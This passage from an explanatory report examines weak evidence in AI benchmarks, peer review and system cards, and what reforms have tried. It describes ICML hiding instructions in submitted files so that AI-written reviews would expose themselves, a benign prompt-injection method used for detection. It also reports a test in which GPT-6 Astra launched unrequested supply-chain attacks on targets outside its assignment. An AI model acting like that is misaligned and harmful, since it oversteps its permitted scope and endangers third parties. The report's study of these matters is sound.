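The effect size is the average lead divided by the standard deviation of the leads across tasks. Here it is 3.2 / 9.4, or 0.34. Oh counts 0.2 or less as a failure, so A passes.

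The win rate is the share of tasks on which the model with the better average wins. A wins one task in five, a win rate of 20%. Oh counts a win rate of 60% or less as a failure.

The breakdown point is the smallest share of tasks whose removal would eliminate the lead. Without task 1, A averages 68.75 and B averages 69.75, so the breakdown point is one task in five, or 20%. Oh counts 20% or less as a failure, so A fails this check too. A would be a good choice for someone whose work resembles task 1, but B would be slightly better for everyone else.

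Oh applied the three checks to every pair of the top 20 models on each of ten public leaderboards (14 models on the two forecasting leaderboards). The next table also shows how often a standard significance test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, found a difference between the models in a pair.

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Pairs that fail at least one check | Pairs that differ significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
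| HELM MMLU (exam questions) | 57 | 39% | 75% |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 42% | 64% |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 44% | 49% |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 46% | 9% |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 54% | 36% |
| TabArena regression (tables of data) | 13 | 58% | 38% |
| TabArena multiclass | 8 | 59% | 7% |
| TabArena binary | 30 | 61% | 44% |
| TSFM, absolute error (forecasting) | 72 | 62% | 58% |
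| TSFM, squared error | 72 | 75% | 65% |

Across the ten leaderboards, 891 of the 1,702 pairs (52%) fail at least one check. But the leaderboards aren't all independent, because three are parts of TabArena and two use the same forecasting data with different measures of error. On the two language-model leaderboards, about 42% of pairs fail. Peer review at ICML let through Oh's claim that failure rates stay above 50% on all ten leaderboards even with a more lenient threshold. That can't be right, because four of them are already below 50% with the normal thresholds.

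Passing all three checks doesn't guarantee that a lead is real. On Open ASR and TabArena multiclass, which have only eight datasets each, at least 41% of model pairs pass the checks, but fewer than a tenth differ significantly. On the forecasting leaderboard with squared error, by contrast, at least 40% of pairs differ significantly but fail at least one check. Its 72 datasets make it easy to establish that two models differ, even if the one with the better average isn't consistently better.

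On HELM MMLU, failures were most common among the top ten models, where most state-of-the-art claims are made. Testing these models on 57 subjects instead of seven barely changed the failure rate.

These are leaderboards, not papers, so Oh's results don't show how many accepted papers make claims that their own tables fail to support. Oh also measured the share of papers that mention "state-of-the-art" in the abstract, which was often above 30% at the main conferences, but some of those papers may only be describing other people's models. The study does show that a better average, the usual evidence for a state-of-the-art claim, often comes without the other properties readers expect.

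### Is the barrier institutional?

Oh infers that the obstacle to better practice is institutional rather than technical. Researchers have had suitable statistics since at least 2006, and the checks need no new experiments. A few benchmarks already report uncertainty with almost no extra effort, yet authors keep making the same claims.

As with missing error bars, this is strong evidence against the explanation that better methods don't exist. It also suggests that reviewers' lack of time isn't the main problem here, because counting the wins in a five-row table takes seconds.

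The argument against ignorance as an explanation is weaker. Critics have published warnings for twenty years, but the typical author or reviewer may not have read them, especially at conferences that have more than doubled in size since 2020. Oh didn't ask any authors or reviewers whether they had.

"Institutional" also covers both individual rewards and lock-in. Oh writes that authors can't shift the equilibrium alone, which sounds like lock-in. But the causes Oh lists sound more like rewards: bold claims help a paper get published, and no conference penalises exaggeration. If every other author switched to modest wording, a bold claim would stand out even more, so an informal agreement to write modestly probably wouldn't last.

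An experiment could test whether reviewers reward exaggeration by giving them the same paper with one of two abstracts, one claiming state-of-the-art performance and the other "the lowest average error on these eight datasets". Higher scores for the bold version would be good evidence that they do. Equal scores would make habit or ignorance a more likely explanation for exaggerated claims. Oh doesn't report such an experiment, so the inference is plausible but unproven.

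### New ideas, repeated tests and null results

Evidence on how reviewers treat new ideas is mixed. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment that randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals and found that highly novel ones got lower scores. They also cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which human judges were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as more novel. Both studies concern funding rather than conference papers. Reviewers may like new variations on familiar methods but distrust unfamiliar ideas, which would fit both results.

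There is hardly any direct evidence on how reviewers treat replications and null results in AI. NeurIPS says it welcomes in-depth analysis of the limits of existing methods, and FrenchWeb's *NeurIPS 2026* reports that the conference now has a category for negative results. The organisers presumably thought such papers needed help, but nobody seems to have published how often reviewers accept them compared with papers that claim an improvement.

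If reviewers reject null results, the published papers can favour a method that doesn't work. Suppose 20 teams independently try a training trick that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of seeing a gain through luck. There is a 64% chance that at least one team sees a gain and has something to publish. The other teams won't write up their null results if they expect reviewers to reject them. Readers then find at least one paper in favour of the trick and none against, even if every review was fair.

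### Invented references

References offer a rough test of how closely reviewers read, because AI writing tools sometimes invent them and looking one up takes about a minute. According to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, the company GPTZero searched 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and confirmed at least 100 invented references in 51 of them. Each of those 51 papers had at least three reviewers. One paper contained 15 invented references, and another listed a work by "John Doe and Jane Smith".

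GPTZero sells a citation-checking tool, so it has a reason to publicise such cases, though anyone can verify them. The 51 papers are only about 1% of those it searched, and an invented reference doesn't mean a paper's results are wrong. Reviewers may also have caught other invented references among the roughly 16,000 papers that NeurIPS rejected. Still, these fabrications were obvious, and finding them didn't require rerunning an experiment.

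In 2026, ICLR systematically checked submissions for references to works that don't exist. Software extracted the references from each submission and compared them with bibliographic databases and the web. It wrongly flagged many references, such as those whose foreign titles had been translated into English, so area chairs and then the programme chairs checked by hand before rejecting any paper. Software and a little human labour can remove this kind of fault, but the same check can't detect a test that measures the wrong thing.

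### Reviews written by machines

Some reviewers also hand their work to AI. Verma reports that more than half of the researchers in one survey had used AI tools while reviewing. Many of them may have used the tools only to polish their English, which does little harm, but using AI to replace a reviewer's judgement is more serious.

In 2026, ICML let reviewers choose between a policy that banned AI and one that allowed limited help from it. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers then hid an instruction in each submitted file that a person wouldn't see but an AI model would read. The instruction was to include two phrases in the review, drawn at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. The organisers found the phrases in 795 reviews by people who had agreed not to use AI, and rejected 497 papers as a result.

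Those 795 reviews were about 1% of the total, but the true rate of rule-breaking was almost certainly higher. The total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI. The trick was also publicly known for almost the entire review period, and it mainly caught reviewers who gave the file to a model and pasted in its answer.

Verma's team had six OpenAI models review 137 papers submitted to a language-processing conference in 2017. Four of the models accepted nearly all of the papers, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The conference had accepted less than 25% of its submissions.

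The comparison may make the two stricter models look more lenient than they were, because the 137 papers may not have been typical submissions. PeerRead, a public collection of papers and reviews, also contains 137 papers from that conference, of which the conference accepted 88 (64%). If these are the same papers, o3 and GPT-5 accepted about as many as the conference did, though not necessarily the same ones. The models also had no target acceptance rate. These points do less to justify the results of the other four models, which accepted nearly everything.

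Liu and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents wrote papers about experiments that never took place. AI reviewing systems accepted up to 82% of the papers. Some of these systems pointed out signs of misconduct but still gave scores high enough for acceptance.

The largest real trial was more encouraging. AAAI gave each of the 22,977 papers in its full review one clearly labelled AI review, alongside at least two human ones. Authors and committee members who answered a survey rated the AI reviews above the human ones for technical accuracy, and about half of the committee members and chairs agreed that the AI had found problems people would have missed. About one in seven said it had changed their assessment. Some respondents complained that the AI overemphasized small faults. These opinions don't show that AAAI accepted sounder papers.

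### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu and colleagues use a game to show how low-effort papers and shallow reviews could each lead to more of the other. In the game, authors choose between work designed to get accepted and exploratory work, which takes more effort and may not win recognition. Reviewers, whether people or machines, choose between careful assessment and quick judgement from surface signs of quality.

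In their main example, a careful reviewer accepts 45% of the acceptance-oriented papers and 65% of the exploratory ones, and a quick reviewer does the reverse. An accepted paper is worth 1 to its author. Acceptance-oriented work costs 0.1 and exploratory work 0.2. If a share y of reviews are quick, the author can expect

acceptance-oriented work: 0.35 + 0.2y

exploratory work: 0.45 − 0.2y

The two kinds of work benefit authors equally when a quarter of reviews are quick. Above that share, acceptance-oriented work benefits them more, so they start switching to it while most reviews are still careful.

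Reviewers respond to authors in turn. If a share x of authors do acceptance-oriented work, the advantage of quick reviewing over careful reviewing is

−0.2 + 0.4x

Liu and colleagues assume that acceptance-oriented work adds to the reviewing load, so reviewers do better by reviewing quickly once more than half of the work is of this kind. The community ends up in one of two stable states, either careful reviews with exploratory work or quick reviews with acceptance-oriented work. The conference accepts 65% of papers in both states, so counting publications would not distinguish them. If an accepted exploratory paper is worth 1 to science and an accepted acceptance-oriented paper is worth 0.6, the value per submission is 0.65 in the careful state and 0.39 in the quick state.

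That loss comes from the assumed value of 0.6. If the value were 1.2, the quick state would be better (0.78), even though everyone in the model would behave the same way. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose all their numbers for illustration.

The baseline game has lock-in, so the effect of a large enough push lasts after support ends. In one run, a temporary reward for careful reviewing had to continue for 43 units of model time, which don't correspond to months or years, to have a permanent effect.

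Faster production can turn this lock-in into a problem of individual rewards. If AI tools let acceptance-oriented authors write two papers in the time an exploratory author writes one, they can expect 2 × 0.35 = 0.70 even when every reviewer is careful, against 0.45 for exploratory work. The careful state is then no longer stable, and a one-off push toward it would no longer be enough. By the model's measure, the bad state would also produce more total value (2 × 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.78), because it produces twice as many papers. This ignores the time people spend finding the good ones, and a conference that accepts only a quarter of its submissions couldn't take them all.

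The model's least certain link is the one from papers to reviewers' workload. ICML requires people with four or more submissions to review unless they claim an exemption, so authors who write more papers also do more reviewing. AAAI's committee grew faster than its submissions. Liu and colleagues accept that recruiting enough reviewers can break the cycle. But the new recruits may be less able to review carefully, and the model doesn't include reviewers' experience.

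### Safety work that skips review

Speed is the best reason to publish safety research on a forum or a company website instead of at a conference, because a warning about a model is most useful while people are still deciding how to use it. A paper submitted to NeurIPS by 6 May 2026 had to wait 141 days for a decision, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra three weeks before the decision date. In August, after that year's NeurIPS deadline, OpenAI published its technical report on the July attack on Hugging Face.

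Authors can post a preprint at once and submit it for review later, so speed doesn't explain why some skip review altogether. Company employees have less need for conference papers in their careers. Some useful work, such as a two-page note reporting a bug in a popular test, also fits the conference format badly. Null results are easier to publish on a forum because it doesn't limit the number of posts it accepts.

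Authors who skip peer review may get no competent readers. A conference finds at least two or three people to read even a dull paper by an unknown author, but a forum post has no such guarantee. Forum users may also vote for conclusions they already like.

Readers of a system card also have less leverage than conference reviewers. A reviewer can ask for a missing comparison, and authors who want their paper accepted have a strong reason to provide it within days. A company has no such reason to answer a reader who asks how many versions of the model it tested.

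Anonymity matters too, especially when the authors work for powerful companies. During ICLR's 2026 review, somebody exploited a flaw in the reviewing software and released the names of many authors, reviewers and area chairs. According to ICLR, reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion followed immediately. Forum users can write under pseudonyms, but an employee or job applicant who publicly criticises a laboratory's work takes a risk that an anonymous reviewer usually doesn't.

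The loss from skipping peer review is easy to overstate because conference reviewers miss so much. Forum readers sometimes check more, as the LessWrong review of Anthropic's system card shows, and they can keep commenting for years, while conference reviewers stop once a decision is made. Nobody seems to have compared error rates in reviewed and unreviewed safety work. If the 2014 follow-up is a guide, conferences are best at rejecting the worst papers, so unreviewed safety work probably varies more in quality, but the best of it is probably no worse.

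Conference review would therefore fix only some of the faults in system cards. Reviewers could demand error margins, a definition of refusal and the same comparison models throughout. But they would need the company's own testing records to learn which tests it had left out.

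## What conferences and benchmark makers have tried

Conference organisers can do more about weak evidence than individual reviewers, because they write the rules every author has to follow. Since 2019 they have asked for code, required checklists, opened new categories of paper and punished reviewers. They have usually counted how many people complied but seldom checked whether the research improved, and they have almost never had a comparison group of similar papers that weren't subject to the reform.

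### Code and checklists

In 2019 NeurIPS started a programme to make results easier to reproduce, so that someone else could get the same result from the same code and data. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the programme's three parts: a policy on sharing code, a checklist, and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers.

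The code policy made it easier for readers to check papers, since they would no longer have to rebuild a method from its description. The organisers expected code but didn't require it, and authors could supply it as late as the final version of an accepted paper.

| Conference | Policy on code | Papers with code at submission | Accepted papers with code in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors may submit it | no figure | under 50% |
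| ICML 2019 | Organisers "highly encourage" it and consider it in decisions | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Organisers expect it but don't require it | 40% | 74.4% |

A rise of more than 24 points in a year is large for a policy with no penalty. But both conferences in the 2019 rows had a policy, so the table can't show how much of the rise came from the policies and how much from a general trend towards sharing code. The table also counts links to code, whether or not the code works. In Chu and colleagues' later study of safety benchmarks, the code ran as supplied for only half of the papers that provided it.

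About 40% of authors said they had provided code at submission, and at least one reviewer confirmed it for 71.5% of those papers, though some reviewers may have overlooked a link. The reviewers, who were volunteers with a few weeks to work, reported code in 5,298 reviews. They had looked at the code for 2,255 of those reviews and found it useful for 1,315.

The checklist was meant to help authors who forgot to report important details or didn't know they should. It asked whether their paper included, for example, a clear definition of each measure (87% said yes) and error bars. For error bars, 36% answered "not applicable", although only 9% of submissions gave theory as their main subject. So at least 27% of submissions were mainly about something other than theory but still marked error bars as not applicable. Only 34% of reviewers found the answers useful. Pineau and colleagues, several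 of whom helped run the conference, acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence that papers improved.

Language-processing conferences introduced a similar checklist in 2020. In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) compared the answers from 10,405 submissions to four conferences with manual checks of older papers. Authors reported more about settings, computing costs and the spread of their results after the checklist arrived, though the improvement may then have stalled. The comparison is biased in the checklist's favour because researchers had read the older papers themselves but relied on authors' own answers for the newer ones.

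They also found that reviewers rated papers with code as more reproducible, by 0.30 points on a five-point scale, but the conferences accepted papers with and without code at nearly the same rate. Authors could therefore expect little reward from the conferences for the work of preparing code for release.

Submissions with more "yes" answers on the form had higher acceptance rates, perhaps because careful authors write better papers anyway. But submissions with "yes" in every box were accepted less often than this trend would predict. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of the people who submitted them filled in the form without thinking.

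EMNLP, one of the same conferences, later published the checklists of every paper it accepted in 2025. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) examined 3,214 of them. In the main track, they judged 44.9% of the reasons given for a "no" to be poor, usually because the reason was very short or missing, and found contradictory answers in 6% of the checklists. A short reason can be a good one, so the 44.9% may be too harsh. The contradictions are harder to excuse, and EMNLP accepted those papers too. Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count, but this would probably make poor reasons longer without improving them.

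NeurIPS now rejects, without review, any paper that lacks a checklist. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) still contains the checklist's instructions, which allow a "no" with a justification and give as an example that error bars would be "too computationally expensive". The form doesn't distinguish between researchers who would have to train a huge model five times, for whom this is a fair excuse, and those who ran a finished model on 500 questions. For the second group it's a poor excuse, since they can calculate the uncertainty from the number of questions with one line of arithmetic.

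### Broader impact statements

In 2020 NeurIPS also required every paper to discuss its possible good and bad effects on society. The idea was that researchers would notice harms if they had to write about them. Reviewers could refer worrying papers to a panel of ethics experts, but *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes that NeurIPS disclosed little about rejections on ethical grounds.

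For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. NeurIPS had pointed authors to a 191-word example, so many may have copied its format. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, with rates ranging from 25% in theory to 1% in work on the social aspects of machine learning. The shortest statements read "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, so at least some authors with a commercial interest took the task seriously.

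Statements used words like "positive" more often than words like "negative" (an average of 4.6 times, compared with 3.6). This is crude evidence of bias, because both words have technical meanings in machine learning. But authors had a reason to play down harms, since admitting one gives reviewers something to object to.

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year and moved the subject into the checklist as a question about negative impacts. Its organisers said authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Other conferences adopted weaker versions. According to *Atomist or Holist?* (2022), CVPR 2022 "strongly encourages" a discussion of negative impacts.

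Ashurst and colleagues reasonably think that one year with thin guidance was too short a trial to judge. There was also nothing to compare the statements with, and word counts can't show whether anyone changed or abandoned a project. Jinnath and Zhao report that 53% of EMNLP authors dismissed the risks of their work in the 2025 checklist. Comparing this with the 10% who opted out in 2020 wouldn't show that the checklist made things worse, because the fields, questions and definitions all differ.

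### A track for datasets and benchmarks

NeurIPS created its Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021 because, its founders wrote, there were "currently not enough incentives" to publish work on datasets and benchmarks at the conference. Reviewers in the main track looked for new methods, so someone who spent a year building a careful test might not have been able to publish it there. The new track gave researchers a way to publish that work at NeurIPS.

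The early NeurIPS questionnaire for dataset papers, which *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) reproduces, covers documentation, long-term access and reproducible results. NeurIPS tightened its rules on licences in 2022 and later required Croissant, a standard file format for describing datasets so that software can read the descriptions. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) argues that these rules mostly produce descriptions of data and barely address its quality.

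Most papers have complied with the Croissant rule. *Croissant Baker* (2026) found the metadata file for 426 of the 497 papers the track accepted in 2025, or 85.7%. Of the 425 papers that gave a public address for a dataset, 423 had the file, as did three of the 72 that gave none. The main hosting sites generate most of the file automatically, so authors could comply with almost no effort. Compliance is not evidence of construct validity, because a benchmark that fails to measure refusal can still have a flawless metadata file.

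*On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compares 232 dataset papers from the track's first three years with papers in scientific data journals, which are the closest thing to a control group.

| What the paper discusses | Data journals | NeurIPS track |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on generalising from the data | 8.14% | 65.08% |
| Social concerns | 12.35% | 58.36% |

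The gap is very large, and it is in the assumptions that people usually leave unwritten. Part of it must come from the subject matter, since a journal paper on soil samples raises fewer social concerns than a collection of chatbot conversations. A comparison with datasets published at NeurIPS before 2021 would be fairer, though the founders say there were few of them.

The track also rewarded people for releasing benchmarks, although the field already had plenty. In 2026 NeurIPS renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets and invited negative results, audits of old benchmarks and studies of how tests fail. A submission no longer needs to "beat a baseline". Anyone submitting a dataset must explain what claims its data can support and under what assumptions, which is close to what Freiesleben and Zezulka say an evaluation needs.

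Other new rules are stricter. NeurIPS can reject a paper without review if reviewers can't access its data or required code. It also made double-blind review the default, which should reduce the advantage of a famous name. By contrast, a submission that omits the new responsible-AI metadata fields will be flagged, write Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*. These rules first apply to papers for the December 2026 conference, so nobody has been able to measure their effects yet.

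### ICML punishes its reviewers

Most of these reforms put the burden on authors, but ICML's 2026 rules on AI-written reviews put some of it on reviewers, who had previously faced almost no consequences for carelessness.

Authors could also choose between banning AI and allowing limited help. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, they could insist that only reviewers under the ban read their paper, if they accepted the ban for their own reviewing. The 497 papers that Agarwal and colleagues rejected after planting their hidden instructions belonged to 398 offenders. Another 108 offenders had no paper that could be rejected under this rule. The organisers also removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews.

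The detection seems to have been fair. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and a person checked every case. No reviewer who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the ban.

The penalty was milder than it sounds. ICML accepts about 27% of papers, so most of the penalized papers would have been rejected anyway, and their authors could submit them elsewhere within months. It also punished co-authors who had done nothing wrong, but it gave reviewers a personal reason to keep their word.

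Ben Recht, who studies machine learning at Berkeley, attacked the whole exercise in *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*. He complains that ICML based its policy on a survey that only 74 of 500 reviewers answered. The margin of error is about plus or minus 11 points, without accounting for any bias in who replied. However, ICML ran two surveys and used them to offer a choice, which requires less precision than a ban for everyone would have.

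Recht's deeper objection is that every new rule makes reviewing more mechanical, and people hand mechanical work to language models. The EMNLP checklists give this some support. He also expects reviewers to remove the hidden instructions next time, which seems likely.

Other parts of the essay are less well supported. Recht calls the accepted papers a "random subset", but the two NeurIPS committees of 2021 agreed more often than chance would predict. He says ICML rejected 800 of 33,000 papers, but ICML reports rejecting 497 of 24,661, and 800 is roughly the number of flagged reviews. He also says psychology's pursuit of cheats in the 2010s left the field no better off. Bogdan found that the field's published results became stronger in those years. Changes in what journals accepted probably contributed more to this than the scandals did.

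Nobody knows yet whether the reviews improved. Agarwal and colleagues say they did not judge quality. ICML has promised in its *LLM Policy* to analyse the reviewing data, and it could learn something by comparing reviewers who had no preference and ended up under different policies. In 2026, ICLR instead allowed people to use AI if they disclosed it, and rejected papers that used it extensively without disclosure. NeurIPS is running an experiment on how reviewers use language models, which may be the most useful response.

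### Repairing the tests

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) set out 46 criteria for a good benchmark, from its design to its retirement, and scored 24 well-known benchmarks against them. Most didn't report statistical significance and weren't easy to replicate. The researchers also published a checklist for future benchmarks. There is little evidence so far of how many benchmark makers use it, and they face no penalty for ignoring it.

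Advice on error bars has gone a little further. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic recommends comparing two models question by question. Suppose model A gets 90% of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 87%. Treating the two scores as independent, the margin of error on the 3-point gap is

1.96 × √((0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 1,000) = 2.8 points

But models tend to fail on the same hard questions. If the correlation between their answers is 0.5, the margin shrinks to 2.0 points, with no extra testing. When several questions share one passage of text, however, they partly repeat each other, and the true margin is wider than the simple formula gives.

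Anthropic partly follows this advice in its system cards. It is unclear whether others have recently started to, because the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed go back to 2018.

Replacing a benchmark's questions is a better-tested reform, partly because the old questions provide a comparison. In 2019, Recht and three colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new set, but their ranking barely changed. In 2024, researchers at the company Scale AI created about 1,200 new school arithmetic problems modelled on a popular benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, which suggests they had learned the old test too well, but the leading models' scores hardly dropped.

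LiveBench regularly adds new questions, and OpenAI drew half its jailbreak prompts for Astra from a source it kept out of training. Both measures address leaked questions and, as the theory of hidden tests predicts, narrow training for a known test. They don't help if the questions measure the wrong thing, and when a benchmark's questions change, scores from different editions aren't strictly comparable.

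In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. They cover choosing a benchmark for a stated purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. A common reference could weaken lock-in, because researchers could cite it to reviewers who ask why a paper departs from custom. But the practices are still a draft, voluntary and unenforced, so researchers may not adopt them. Weidinger and colleagues describe how American car safety improved under government standards, and note that the campaigner Ralph Nader credited much of the improvement to enforcement, including the recall of millions of vehicles and tyres.

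### Giving credit for finding mistakes

Conferences also lack a good way to correct papers they have published. Journals can retract a paper or attach a correction, but the largest machine-learning conferences mostly leave this to the authors. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*.

One example is a 2022 ICML paper that claimed to protect privacy without any trade-off and won an outstanding-paper award. Nicholas Carlini and two colleagues then reported that the method gave no more privacy than a naive alternative. Another researcher found that a new training method had been compared with a badly tuned rival. He published this only on Twitter, because he thought the field wouldn't value a paper about it. Published critiques get little attention. One in the online journal *Distill* has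 2% as many citations as the paper it criticises.

Under the proposal, a conference would review critiques by standards specific to critiques, exclude nit-picking, link each critique to the original paper and let the original authors respond. Main tracks sometimes accept critiques and even give them awards, but Schaeffer and colleagues say reviewers are often indifferent to whether an earlier paper was wrong.

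The researchers who proposed a "Refutations and Critiques" track for AI conferences admit that much of their evidence is anecdotal, and several of the refutations they cite are their own. Refutations can also be wrong. In one they mention, the authors first claimed that a defence against attacks had failed, then found errors in their own experiments and revised the claim. The proposal appeared in NeurIPS's position-paper track, according to *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026). Li (2025) makes the same case for statistics in *A Case for a "Refutations and Critiques" Track in Statistics Journals*. Neither field seems to have set up a track under that name, although the renamed NeurIPS track now welcomes critiques of evaluations.

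Replication has made more progress. In the 2019 challenge, volunteers claimed 173 papers to replicate, about 12% of those NeurIPS accepted, and produced 84 reports for review. Many did it as coursework. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* describes how the organisers kept raising the reward, from publication in a small specialist journal to publication in the better-known *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), then to the challenge's own conference in 2025 and an official NeurIPS track in 2026.

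The track offers less credit than it appears to, because NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires TMLR to accept a paper first and keeps it out of the NeurIPS proceedings. The author gets a journal paper and a slot at the conference, but not the NeurIPS publication that hiring committees look for on a CV. NeurIPS calls the arrangement an experiment. Smaldino and McElreath's simulations also give a reason for caution, since credit for replication slowed the decline in the quality of methods but did not stop it.

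### Registering a study before the results exist

Registered reports change authors' incentives more radically. Authors submit their question and method before they have results, and the journal decides at that point whether to publish. Because a null result doesn't hurt their chances of publication, authors have little reason to keep searching for a positive one.

The best-known evidence comes from psychology. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The data supported each paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

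The whole gap can't be attributed to registration, because researchers chose the format themselves and may have chosen it for ideas they doubted. More than half of the registered reports were replications, which people often attempt because they distrust the original result. But even among those that tested something new, only about half of the results were positive.

In medicine, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of ways to treat or prevent heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 (8%) did.

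Twelve of those 25 later trials found a benefit on some other outcome. Without registration, researchers could have been tempted to present that benefit as the main result, and the success rate would have looked much like the old one. But ordinary heart treatment had also improved by then, which left new treatments less to add, and comparing the two periods can't rule this out as a reason for the fall in positive results. The fall also doesn't prove that the remaining positive results are true.

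AI researchers have tried preregistration only on a small scale, such as in workshops at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021 that reviewed proposals before the experiments were run. Preregistration is difficult in AI partly because experiments can be quick. A researcher can run one on Monday, see that it works and register it on Tuesday, whereas a clinical trial for heart disease takes years, so nobody can secretly run it before registering it.

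Registration makes more sense when the thing being tested doesn't exist yet or is out of the researcher's reach. Before it finishes training its next model, a company could state which safety tests it will run, with which settings and how many versions. Readers could then see which results were missing from the system card. This would directly address selective reporting, though a company would need a reason to agree to it.

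### A place for alignment research

Some safety work produces no benchmark score, so it fits badly at conferences where scores are the usual evidence. Lotfi and colleagues propose protected venues for work that can't be compared on a benchmark. Their main example is the language-processing community around ACL, a conference with its own standards. Researchers there kept working on translation for decades, and their ideas contributed to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and later to AlphaFold2, which predicts protein shapes.

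Machine translation is an odd example, because Lotfi and colleagues also use it to show how benchmarks hold ideas back. Neural translation existed by 1997 but for many years lost out to statistical systems that scored better. A separate venue can sustain research on a subject while still relying on benchmarks.

A dedicated venue for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, could supply reviewers who know the subject and welcome a careful null result. But they might be too few and too friendly with each other to be strict. A new venue also starts without prestige, so an author looking for a job might still prefer NeurIPS.

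### Paperwork or a different reward

These reforms differ most in what they do for a careful author and to a careless one.

| Reform | What careful work earns | What careless work costs |
|---|---|---|
| Checklists | Very little | Nothing, if the form is complete |
| Impact statements | Nothing measurable | Possible referral to ethics reviewers |
| Advice to benchmark makers | A more useful test | Nothing |
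| Datasets track | A NeurIPS paper | Rejection if reviewers can't get the data |
| ICML's review rules | Nothing | The reviewer's own submission |
| Replication track | A journal paper and a place at NeurIPS | Rejection by the journal |
| Registered reports | Acceptance before the results are known | Visible departures from the plan |

Checklists, impact statements and published advice are mostly paperwork. Paperwork can work well when a fault is a simple omission that is easy to fix, as with the Croissant files, and code sharing rose quickly after little more than a request. But when the fix might weaken a paper's main claim, as error bars can, authors can easily fill in the form and change nothing.

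The other reforms change people's incentives, but they can reward the wrong thing. The datasets track rewarded new benchmarks for five years before NeurIPS revised it to more clearly reward checking old ones. ICML punished reviewers who broke their promises about AI use, but the hidden instructions it used to catch them could not detect a lazy review written without AI.

Conferences could easily test which kind of reform works better. NeurIPS, which has already run two-committee experiments, could tell a randomly chosen group of reviewers to reject any state-of-the-art claim that lacks a measure of uncertainty, then check whether the final versions of the papers they reviewed include more such measures than other papers do.

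## What outside testing, disclosure laws and audits have changed

Conferences have no power over a company's system card, but outside testers can check its claims, and lawmakers can require the company to publish more or undergo an audit. Testers and lawmakers have both become much more active since 2025, but many of the measures they have announced haven't started yet.

### What outside testers get to see

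Third-party evaluation means testing by people outside the developer's organization. The testers include university researchers, firms that a developer hires, government institutes and non-profits such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Their usual terms are roughly as follows, though individual agreements vary.

| Tester | What it gets | Who pays | Who chooses the questions | Who decides what to publish |
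|---|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | The public product, or a model anyone can download | Universities and grants | The researchers | The researchers |
| Hired firms | Often early access | The developer | Mostly the developer | Mostly the developer |
| METR | Early access, sometimes internal records | Donors, while companies give free access to models | METR, within the access it has | METR, after the company has checked for secrets |
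| British and American government institutes | Early access, if the company agrees | Taxpayers | The institute | The institute, often after consulting the company |

Testers with public access can answer some important questions, such as how chatbots respond to teenagers in a crisis, which Yu and colleagues tested. But they can't examine a model before release, switch off its safeguards or see how the company handles it internally. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had been off for some conversations for eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). Someone testing the public product could hardly have found this lapse.

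The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on. Nobody had asked it to do this, and the targets were outside its assignment. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The institute reported these results on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began rolling out the model, so early customers had to decide whether to use it without them.

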